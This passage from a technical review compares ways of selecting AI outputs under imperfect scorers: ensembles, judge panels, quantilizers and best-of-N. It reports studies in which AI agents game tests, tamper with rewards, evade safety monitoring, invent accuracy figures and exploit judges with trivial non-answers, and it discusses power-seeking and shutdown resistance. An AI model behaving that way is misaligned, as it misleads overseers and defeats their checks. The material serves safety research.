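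Disagreement measures the part of the error that averaging removes. The expected variance among the K scores is σ²(1 − r)(K − 1)/K, which is 32% of σ² in this example. The remaining 68% stays in the mean. If r rose to 0.9, disagreement would fall to 8% and the mean's share would rise to 92%. The scorers would agree more while their average became less reliable, so low disagreement does not show that a score is right.

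Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. Raising a candidate's assumed true value and lowering every scorer's assumed error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Three scores near 10 for patch C are equally consistent with an excellent patch and with one that fools every scorer. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as a trial run of the payroll. A stronger judge provides less reliable evidence than a trial run, because its random errors look exactly like an error that all the scorers share.

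### Five small scorers and a large one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test of ensembles against this problem in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using the scores of a 7-billion-parameter "gold" scorer as the true value. A 1.4-billion-parameter proposer wrote pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, and the gold scorer labelled the pairs. They then trained five scorers on those labels, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments.

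Coste and colleagues trained the five scorers on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels because human raters often disagree at least that much.

The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all ended up about 30% above the average single scorer with clean labels, and about 75% above it with flipped labels. As N grew, true value did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty, and it declined under the mean only with flipped labels. The percentages are for N = 12,500, and a single scorer may do best at a much smaller N.

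The results were weaker in reinforcement learning, where the combined score served as the reward for retraining the proposer. The minimum and the variance penalty only reduced the decline in true value, but adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it with almost no loss of performance. Eliminating the decline with a single scorer required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced performance.

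Coste and colleagues also measured how much the scorers disagreed during this training. With flipped labels, the variance among the scorers grew about 2.5-fold when the proposer trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that the mean rewarded answers that only some scorers overrated. Four scorers did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked.

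The design favoured ensembles in one respect, because the same model labelled the training data and judged the results. The only errors in the labels were therefore the random flips. If human raters had labelled the data, all five scorers would have learned the same error from any bias the raters shared.

### Separate pretraining and the exploits that survived

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained scorers on human judgements and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 scorers for each size and task.

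This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with scorers from separately pretrained copies and one with scorers that shared a pretrained copy and differed only in fine-tuning, much like the scorers Coste and colleagues used.

All 25 scorers were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they often selected different candidates. When choosing among 64 summaries of a Reddit post, two scorers with 3 billion parameters picked the same summary 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not.

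The table shows how often the selected answer beat an unselected one, according to a larger reward model. The selector chose among 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies. With a single scorer, the selected answer won 85.3% of the time on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue.

| Rule | Summaries, shared pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Dialogue, shared pretraining | Dialogue, separate pretraining |
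|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Separate pretraining improved every rule, and the plain mean did best in every column. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller scorers on summaries, where individual scorers were less reliable. The larger reward model was trained on the same human data as the scorers, so it may share some of their errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, also rated the ensembles above single scorers, but in its ratings the advantage of separate pretraining was significant only on summaries.

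Eisenstein and colleagues then retrained proposers on the ensembles' scores and looked for exploits that every member rewarded. They found five, even with separate pretraining:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the human-rated data were lists, and people did not prefer them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the post also doubled.
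- When the scorers checked news summaries for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave the scorers less to find wrong.

Disagreement among the scorers did not reveal these exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that their disagreement is informative about close calls, but that far from the training data the scorers may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Retraining the proposer moves its answers much further from that data than picking the best of 64 does, so best-of-N alone may not produce such extreme answers.

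### Panels of language-model judges

Many developers now ask general language models to score answers by judging whether an answer is correct or which of two is better. Models from different companies might seem more independent than five copies of T5. To test this, Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using questions that had each been labelled by 100 people.

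On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for the variance of the mean can be rewritten as σ² divided by an effective number of scorers,

K / [1 + (K − 1) · r],

which is about 2.2 for this panel. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time.

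The majority vote did no better than the best single judge. It was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best judge, and it was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points worse on two other datasets. However, Kohli used the human labels to identify the best judge. A developer without labels would not know which judge to trust, and using a panel at least avoids relying on a single poor one.

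More capable judges can share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91–93% of comparisons. Together, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On the same comparisons, the error correlation was only 0.20 among five smaller open models, which were each right about 66% of the time.

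On these numbers, a second judge may add little. Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Both are then wrong on 4.8% of comparisons, so the second judge catches only about 40% of the first one's errors. An open model's errors have a correlation of 0.07 with those of a frontier judge, so it would catch about 55% of the frontier judge's errors, but it would also disagree with about a third of the frontier judge's correct verdicts.

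Adding the five open models to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On general comparisons, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On safety comparisons, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three.

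Shared errors can arise when a judge would make the same mistake as the proposer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges systematically overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers.

Giving the scorers different weights helps if some are much better than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) used 33 reward models and language-model judges to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Giving the better scorers more weight raised success by up to 11.2 percentage points over a plain average, though that comparison used correct answers to identify the better scorers. In Kohli's panel, where the judges were similarly accurate, the weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

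Afrin and Shihab compared the main rules directly, using five scorers to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school-maths questions. Selecting by the mean gave a correct answer to 12 questions, the minimum and the disagreement penalty to 13 each, and the best single scorer to 9. A perfect selector would have found the correct answer to 44. The proposer solved only 3% of questions per attempt, so the test could not have detected a small difference between the rules. But the results give no reason to expect much from replacing the mean with a more cautious rule.

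Researchers also use panels to measure exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a training judge's scores with those of three frontier models, counting a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. This is the minimum rule applied to yes-or-no scores. It is stricter than any single judge, but it misses any exploit that fools all three models as well as the training judge.

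### Candidates that fool several scorers at once

Some exploits work on many judges without any special effort. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten trivial non-answers, such as a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted one of them as a correct solution up to 35% of the time, and other leading models of the period, including Claude 4 Sonnet, were also vulnerable. Judges trained to reject such answers accepted almost none.

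Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a similarly wide range among seven open judges. Some accepted certain non-answers on more than 60% of problems, while one small specialised judge accepted each of them on at most 0.4%. Under the minimum rule, adding that judge would block nearly all of these non-answers, while adding several more general-purpose judges might block far fewer.

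More elaborate exploits may transfer less well. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that a target scorer rated highly and a second scorer rated poorly. Among three of the best reward models of the time, one gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. In 79–100% of the attacks that people checked, the target scorer gave the higher score to an answer that they judged to be worse.

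Attacks on one of these models transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on the other two did not transfer to each other. An ensemble would therefore have caught many of these attacks. But the search rewarded disagreement, so it would tend to find the exploits that an ensemble can catch. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss answers that every scorer overrates.

They also found that disagreement between two scorers that differed only in training seed correlated at −0.05 with true value on ordinary answers, compared with −0.70 on the attacks. A disagreement penalty may therefore add mostly noise when all the candidates are ordinary, which could explain why the mean score often works as well without it.

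Bukharin and colleagues used the attacks to improve a scorer instead of penalising disagreement when selecting candidates. They added about 1,000 attacks to its training data as examples of bad answers, retrained it, and repeated the process once. Proposers trained on the retrained scorer kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary scorer. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble's mean score, or with that mean minus the standard deviation. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

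A few known answers may help more than several extra scorers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a proposer on the average verdict of four language models, and it eventually learned to write wrong solutions that most of them judged correct. In a separate run with a single judge, they gave the judge the correct answer to 1% of the questions, which largely prevented such a collapse. Afrin and Shihab showed that this kind of outside evidence is necessary.

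### Computation, common scales and the harshest scorer

Five scorers need about five times as much memory and scoring time as one. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes ensembles impractical, because good reward models are expensive and organisations usually train only one for each domain. Coste and colleagues reply, in effect, that fine-tuning extra copies of an existing model takes fairly little compute. But copies that share pretraining also share more errors, so pretraining each scorer separately gives better protection, though it takes much more compute.

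*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several ways researchers have tried to reduce the computation that multiple scorers require. A single large network can produce several scores through separate final layers, or each scorer can add a small set of trained weights to a shared model. In one comparison, the added weights protected better than separate final layers. Another method averages the weights of several trained scorers into one model, which takes no more computation to run than a single scorer but gives only one score, leaving no disagreement to penalise.

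The scores also have to be on a common scale. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so only the difference between the two answers' scores matters in training. A scorer could add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 5 for another and still fit the data equally well. These shifts don't change which answer best-of-N picks with one scorer, but they can make an ensemble choose badly.

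In the payroll table, suppose scorer 1 marked every patch 5 points lower. Its ranking would stay the same, but its score would become the minimum for all four patches, so the minimum rule would pick patch C, which scorer 1 overrates. The variance penalty would also pick C, because scorer 1's inflated score of 10 would become a 5, close to the other scorers' 6 and 7. To avoid such shifts, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term in training that pulled the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. Another approach is to subtract each scorer's average and divide by its spread, with both measured on a set of answers kept aside. This corrects for a scorer that gives low scores overall, but not for one that gives low scores only on particular prompts.

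Even on a common scale, the minimum rule becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If each of five scorers wrongly gives a low score to 10% of good candidates, and these errors are independent, 41% of good candidates will get a low score from at least one of the five. If all five made the same errors, the figure would stay at 10%. More diverse scorers make an ensemble harder to exploit, but they also make the minimum rule reject more good candidates.

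## Adaptive proposers and chains of choices

A quantilizer's cap of 1/q applies to only one choice from one fixed proposer. But developers often train the next proposer on the candidates that the selector picked, and agents make many choices in a row before anyone looks at the result. In both cases the factors multiply, so a rule that limits the change from each choice can still allow a very large change overall.

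### How often current agents cheat

The effect of these factors depends on how common exploits already are. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026 the figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and cites Gray Swan's warning that small rates add up when an agent has many chances to cheat. At 0.8% per task, an agent that works through 100 independent tasks has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

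Selection can raise these rates. Suppose a system runs an agent 16 times on each task, the runs are independent, and every cheat outscores all honest work. If the agent cheats with probability p on each run, the system submits a cheat with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ when it picks the highest-scoring run, and at most 4p when it picks at random from the top four.

| Agent | Cheating rate | Best-of-16 | Random pick from the top quarter |
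|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 12% | at most 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 49% | at most 16% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 74% | at most 32% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 96% | at most 74% |

These are illustrative upper figures, and real systems should usually submit fewer cheats. Honest solutions often score as high as cheats. Bhandari and colleagues, for example, found slightly less cheating with selection than without it. Cheating also tends to cluster in certain scenarios. If an agent cheated 4% of the time in every scenario, best-of-16 would submit a cheat on 48% of tasks. If it always cheated in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, its average rate would still be 4%, but best-of-16 would submit a cheat on only 4% of tasks.

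### Training the proposer on what the selector accepts

Suppose a developer samples many drafts, keeps the top tenth by score, trains the proposer to write like them, and repeats the process with the new proposer. If P₀ is the original base distribution and Pₙ the distribution after n rounds, then

Pₙ(y) ≤ P₀(y)/qⁿ,

so three rounds at q = 0.1 allow a factor of 1,000. If the scores stay the same and the new proposer copies the selected drafts exactly, three rounds are equivalent to sampling once from the top thousandth.

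If each round keeps the top 10% of drafts, an exploit that starts out in one draft in 1,000 and outscores everything else would make up 1% of drafts after the first round, 10% after the second and all of them after the third. The guarantee still holds within each round, since the exploit becomes at most ten times as common as it was when that round began. But the exploit is in a tenth of the drafts when the third round begins, so a tenfold increase is enough for it to fill all of them. To limit the total increase to a factor of ten over three rounds, a developer has to keep the top 46% each time. People also have to recheck the disaster rate after each round.

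Even the factor of 1,000 may be too optimistic, because neural networks generalise. A proposer trained on a few successful exploits might learn to satisfy the scorer more generally, including on tasks where the original never cheated. If the original gave an exploit zero probability, no finite factor can bound the increase. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms a representation of what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. If the proposer is reward-seeking, switching to a different scorer may change the candidates as well as their scores, so a developer can't assume that an ensemble will receive the same drafts as the single scorer it replaced.

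In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic deliberately produced an extreme case of reward seeking by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments it knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research. Ordinary training would include fewer exploitable environments, so the experiment is better evidence of how far reward seeking can spread than of how often it does.

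*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two models that DeepSeek built from the same pretrained base. Both were given office-like computing tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, with shortcuts available. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from worked examples, took a forbidden shortcut in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning. The two differ in everything that followed pretraining, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap, though Thaman found the same ordering among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

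A selector with a cap of ten limits V3's exploits to 6% of selected runs, but it gives no guarantee for R1-Zero, since ten times 13.9% is more than 100%. Making the selector more cautious can't restore the 6% limit, because R1-Zero exploits the task 13.9% of the time even with no selection.

The remedy has to act on the proposer or its environment. Thaman hid the grader's files from the agents, protected the evaluation code and checked intermediate steps, which cut the average exploit rate across 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. With a random pick from the top quarter of candidates, the upper limit on the chance of selecting an exploit would fall from 26% to about 3%. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

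### Specification gaming in reasoning models

The exploits in these figures mostly involve code and files. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built a more varied set of eight settings. Specification gaming is their term for an action that scores highly but that a model's users or developers did not intend. The settings are:

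- Two sets of programming problems, one easy and one hard, in which one test expects a wrong output. The model games the task if its code passes every test.
- A data-entry job in which one task file is blank. The model games it by inventing an answer.
- A sales job in which the valid sales fall short of the quota. The model games it by logging invalid ones.
- A customer service chat that should end with a link for rating the model. Gaming means leaving out the link more often when the customer is angry.
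- An email assistant that sees a message recommending a rival assistant. Gaming means hiding it from the user more often than a similar message about a different product.
- Two sets of multiple-choice questions, in which the model learns that a wrong answer or a harmful action will earn a high score.

In the programming settings, a correct program fails the faulty test, so a selector that relied on those tests would always rank the exploit above it. The upper figures for best-of-16 are based on this assumption.

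Every frontier model in the study gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 gamed settings most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. On average, gaming rates were highest for the easy programming problems, the sales job and the questions with a high-scoring wrong answer. All of these models are old as of December 2026, so the comparisons between training methods now matter more than the ranking of models.

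Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained version gamed the settings more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was smallest in a pair whose starting model had already learned from the reasoning of other trained models. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding ones. Coding problems made up much of the training, which fits the idea that proposers learn to exploit the kind of scorer they trained against. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the starting models were sometimes too weak to carry out an exploit.

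Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also gamed at least one setting less when it reasoned more.

Both mitigations changed the prompt. One let the model opt out, for example through a command for giving up on a problem or permission to skip a task. This is the proposer's equivalent of a threshold rule's option to submit nothing. In the data-entry job, this mitigation brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well on the programming problems. Across the three settings where it applied, it helped OpenAI's and xAI's models a great deal and the others little or not at all.

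The other mitigation told the model not to use the specific exploit. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed the settings anyway. The sales exploit almost disappeared, while the programming ones declined only slightly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in real use, because developers can't name exploits they haven't thought of. None of the experiments tested a selection rule.

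### Ten choices in a row

With an agent, the factors can multiply within a single task. Suppose the selector quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan at q = 0.5. The plan's base probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, each given the steps before it. Quantilizing can at most double each of these, so it can make a whole plan up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely.

This limit is reachable. For example, a proposer might be equally likely to choose a quick option or a careful one at each step of a ten-step plan, with the quick one always scoring higher. One careful step is enough to catch any mistake, but ten quick steps destroy the company's records. Without quantilization, the proposer takes ten quick steps in an average of one in 1,024 plans. Quantilizing each step at q = 0.5 removes the careful option every time, so every plan destroys the records.

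Harm compounds like this only when it depends on a combination of steps, or when early steps change what is possible later. If each quick option simply cost the company $10, the proposer's plans would cost it $50 each on average and the quantilizer's $100. Taylor showed that the single-choice guarantee also holds for a series of independent tasks whose harms add up in this way.

To hold the total factor at ten, a designer would have to keep the top 79% of options at each of ten steps, or the top 98% at each of 100 steps, which leaves hardly any selection. Best-of-N compounds in the same way. Picking the best of four complete runs allows a factor of four, whereas picking the best of four actions at each of ten turns allows a factor of about a million. In Bhandari and colleagues' study, the agent that reached the reference solution got there through a series of such choices.

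Thaman's benchmark includes a test of longer chains, in which each task needs the output of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Simple compounding would not produce this pattern. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task being the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its honest work will pass. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Each agent ran only five chains of each length, so the evidence for the jump is limited. But it suggests that the proposer's tendency to cheat changes along a chain, so a rate measured on short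 tasks may underestimate the rate on long ones.

### Selecting whole plans

If the selector instead samples from the top fraction q of complete plans, the cap is 1/q however many steps a plan has. In the example of quick and careful options, quantilizing whole plans at q = 0.5 causes the disaster with a probability of at most 2 in 1,024.

Selecting whole plans also makes better use of a given cap. Suppose a plan has ten steps whose scores are independent and normal with standard deviation one, and the plan's score is their sum. With very large pools, the average gain over no selection is:

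| Rule | Cap on a whole plan | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 93% at each step | 2 | 1.4 |
| Top half of whole plans | 2 | 2.5 |
| Top half at each step | 1,024 | 8.0 |
| Top 1/1,024 of whole plans | 1,024 | 10.7 |

Whole-plan selection does best at both caps, as Taylor's optimality proof implies, but it needs thousands of complete plans to choose from. The third rule needs only a modest pool of options at each step.

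The system also has to produce complete plans before committing to any of them. A coding agent can do this by running several attempts in separate copies of the codebase. An agent that sends emails or moves money can't take back a rejected attempt, so it has to plan in a simulation, and errors in the simulation become errors in the score. If the world responds unpredictably, a fixed list of actions will soon be out of date, so the system should instead select a policy, a rule for how to act in each situation.

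### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked out how to quantilize policies without listing them all. Kosoy's method, quantilal control, applies to a Markov decision process. In this standard model, an agent's actions affect which of a finite set of states it moves to next, and each state has a reward.

The designer names a reference policy, which plays the part of the base distribution. Some states may also carry a hidden penalty that the reward leaves out. The designer doesn't know which states these are, but assumes that the average penalty under the reference policy is at most k. Let Zσ(s) be the share of time that the reference policy σ spends in state s, giving less weight to later times, and let Zπ(s) be the same for a new policy π. Quantilal control picks the policy that maximises

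average reward − k · max over s of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s).

The second term is the largest loss the hidden penalty can cause, which occurs when the penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor.

Suppose the reference policy spends 90% of its time working slowly (a reward of 1 per step), 9% working fast (a reward of 2) and 1% skipping checks (a reward of 3). Suppose also that k is 0.1 and the agent can divide its time freely among the three. Skipping checks all the time multiplies that state's share by 100, so it guarantees 3 − 0.1 × 100 = −7. The reference policy guarantees 1.11 − 0.1 = 1.01. The policy with the highest guarantee works fast 90% of the time and skips checks 10% of the time. It multiplies both shares by 10 and averages 2.1, so it guarantees 2.1 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.1.

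That answer is ordinary quantilization with q = 0.1, applied to time instead of drafts. Usually an agent has to pass through some states to reach others, and the best policy then has no such simple description. Kosoy proved that an algorithm based on linear programming can still find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the weight on future rewards falls by the same fraction at each step, the agent needs to know only the current state to follow the policy. Unlike with an ordinary optimal policy, the agent may have to choose actions at random.

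The method compares shares of time over the whole run, so small increases at each step cannot compound undetected. But the penalty has to be attached to a state. In the example of ten quick steps, the state would have to include the number of quick options taken so far for the disaster to be penalised. The method also forbids any state that the reference policy never visits, because the ratio there is infinite. And it assumes a finite list of states with known transition probabilities, which no one has for a language model working on a computer. Kosoy left the problem of learning in an unknown environment for later work.

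### Choosing a destination at random

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) avoids compounding more simply, by having the agent make only one random choice. In the environments it studies, the observed reward is false in some states, for example because a sensor is broken or the agent has tampered with it. The agent explores until it has seen every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

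Let n be the number of states, of which at most m report false rewards, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that at least a share 1 − δ of the states are truly worth δ or more, as they would be if true rewards were spread evenly. If m is no larger than (1 − δ)n, the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most m/((1 − δ)n), so

average true reward ≥ δ · [1 − m/((1 − δ)n)].

The best choice is δ = 1 − √(m/n), which guarantees an expected true reward of at least (1 − √(m/n))². With 10,000 states, 100 of them corrupt, this gives δ = 0.9 and an expected true reward of at least 0.81. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward could stay permanently in a corrupt state with a true reward of 0.

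The guarantee requires corrupt states to be rare, good ones to be plentiful, and every state to be reachable and safe to visit once. The base distribution weights every state equally, and it has no observed record of safety, as people's ordinary behaviour does. If an agent's own actions can create new corrupt states, m is no longer fixed. Everitt and colleagues present randomising as a partial remedy. They expect more from giving the agent other evidence about its reward, such as human demonstrations, which can sometimes correct the false reports completely.

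### Do satisficers and quantilizers seek power?

These rules attract interest partly because people hope they would avoid a danger of maximising. An agent that maximises almost any goal has reason to stay in operation and keep its options open, since it can achieve little once switched off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that many other ways of deciding, including satisficing and quantilization, share this tendency. Armstrong worried that a satisficer might build a maximiser, but on this argument the satisficer itself tends to seek power.

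Their main example is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser chooses death in two of the six possible orders and survives in the other four. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0. In the other four, it survives with probability one half, so death is never more likely than survival. A quantilizer that samples from the top two thirds behaves the same way if its base distribution gives the three outcomes equal probability.

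The general result concerns any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. Let A be a small set of outcomes, such as death, and B a larger one, such as the two fruits. Suppose that for every setting under which the rule favours A, there are n rearrangements of that setting under which it favours B, and that no two settings favouring A share any of these rearrangements. Turner and Tadepalli call such a rule retargetable and prove that, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. This follows by counting, because each setting that favours A has its own n rearrangements that favour B.

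In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, if a player takes whichever opening action has the highest reward, at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards favour one of four other actions as favour moving down. This result need not hold for a rule that ignores the rewards, such as always moving down.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a quantilizer whose base distribution rarely produces power-seeking actions. Suppose Pac-Man's proposer chooses death 98% of the time and each of two fruits 1% of the time. With q = 0.1, death is still at least 80% likely under all six orders, because the cap limits the fruits to ten times their combined base probability of 2%. Death represents any outcome in which an agent gives up its options, such as accepting a shutdown. If the proposer resists shutdown in one run in 1,000, the quantilizer does so in at most one run in 100, whatever goal its designers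 give it. The theorem is therefore of little concern when the proposer is fixed and well-behaved. It matters more when developers retrain the proposer for each new goal, because the base distribution then changes with the goal and the system as a whole may become retargetable.

The theorem may not imply much even for maximisers. It counts rearrangements of a goal, but designers don't pick utility functions by shuffling numbers among outcomes. That four of the six orders favour survival therefore doesn't mean Pac-Man has a two-thirds chance of surviving. The definition of seeking power is also very broad. A rule that picks among the three outcomes at random, whatever the goal, meets the condition too, because two of the three involve staying alive.

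For the result to apply to trained agents, the whole training process has to be retargetable, from the reward that designers choose to the behaviour that results. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that a reward function changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue that reward in new situations. They argue that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more powerful, since a method that can teach many different tasks is more useful. They present as speculation the conclusion that such agents might take power from people.

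## The same candidates under each rule: harm avoided and value lost

The payroll example has only three patches, so a small change in a threshold or in q can reverse its results. A smoother example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose a proposer writes drafts independently, and on average 999 of every 1,000 are ordinary. The ordinary drafts' scores equal their true values, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining draft exploits the scorer, so it outscores every ordinary draft even though its true value is −10.

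A draft picked at random is worth 0.999 × 0.5 − 0.001 × 10 = 0.49 on average. A perfect selector with a large pool would get almost 1. Every rule falls short of that in two ways, by sometimes picking an exploit and by settling for an ordinary draft that isn't the best:

| Rule | Exploits picked | Lost to exploits | Lost by settling | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
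| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 1.05 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 6.96 | 0.00 | −5.96 |
| First score above 0.9 | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Linear weights above a cutoff | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Soft best-of-N | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Best-of-100, lower-bound score | 3.0% | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
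| Best-of-100, minimum of three scorers | 0.9% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Top tenth, lower-bound score | 0.3% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

### Where the numbers come from

Best-of-N picks an exploit whenever the pool contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ. Otherwise it picks the best of N ordinary drafts, which averages N/(N + 1). Its average true value is therefore

0.999ᴺ · N/(N + 1) − 10 · (1 − 0.999ᴺ).

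The top fraction q of drafts contains every exploit, so a random pick from it is an exploit with probability 0.001/q. The ordinary drafts in it average about 1 − q/2. With q = 0.1 and a very large pool, 1% of picks are exploits and the average over all picks, exploits included, is 0.84. 10.09% of drafts pass a threshold of 0.9, so taking the first one that passes gives almost the same result.

The results for the two weighted rules depend on the exploit's exact score, which the table takes to be barely above 1. Both rules are set to make the top candidate about ten times as likely. They do worse than the top-tenth rule because they give some probability to lower-scoring drafts. If exploits scored 2 instead, the results would stay the same for the rules that use only the ranking or a threshold. But with the same settings, the linear rule would pick exploits 6% of the time and average 0.28.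 Soft best-of-N would pick one 99.5% of the time from a very large pool, or 9.5% of the time from a pool of 100.

For the lower-bound score, suppose the penalty moves 70% of exploits to the bottom of the ranking and misses the other 30%. The missed exploits still rank at the top and make up 0.03% of drafts, so best-of-100 picks one with probability 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 3%.

The row with three scorers adds two to the original one. Each new scorer independently overrates 30% of exploits, so only 9% get a high score from both. Assuming independence is optimistic. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found among three frontier judges, 21% of exploits would get a high score from both, and the average would fall from 0.89 to 0.76.

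### The best q and the best N

Each exploit loses 11 compared with a perfect pick, since it costs 10 and takes the place of a draft worth about 1. For a random pick from the top fraction q,

average true value ≈ 1 − q/2 − 0.011/q.

Lowering q reduces the first loss and increases the second. The best balance is where the slope is zero, so 1/2 = 0.011/q² and q = √0.022, or about 0.15. The average is then 0.85, which is also the score at the cutoff, as it should be at the best q. Taking the first draft that scores above 0.85 would do equally well.

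More generally, if exploits have base probability ε and are worth −H, the best q and the resulting total loss are both about √(2(1 + H)ε). Best-of-N loses about 1/N + (1 + H)εN, which has a minimum of 2√((1 + H)ε) at N = 1/√((1 + H)ε). A well-tuned quantilizer therefore loses about 71% as much as a well-tuned best-of-N. In this example the best N is 9, with an average of 0.80.

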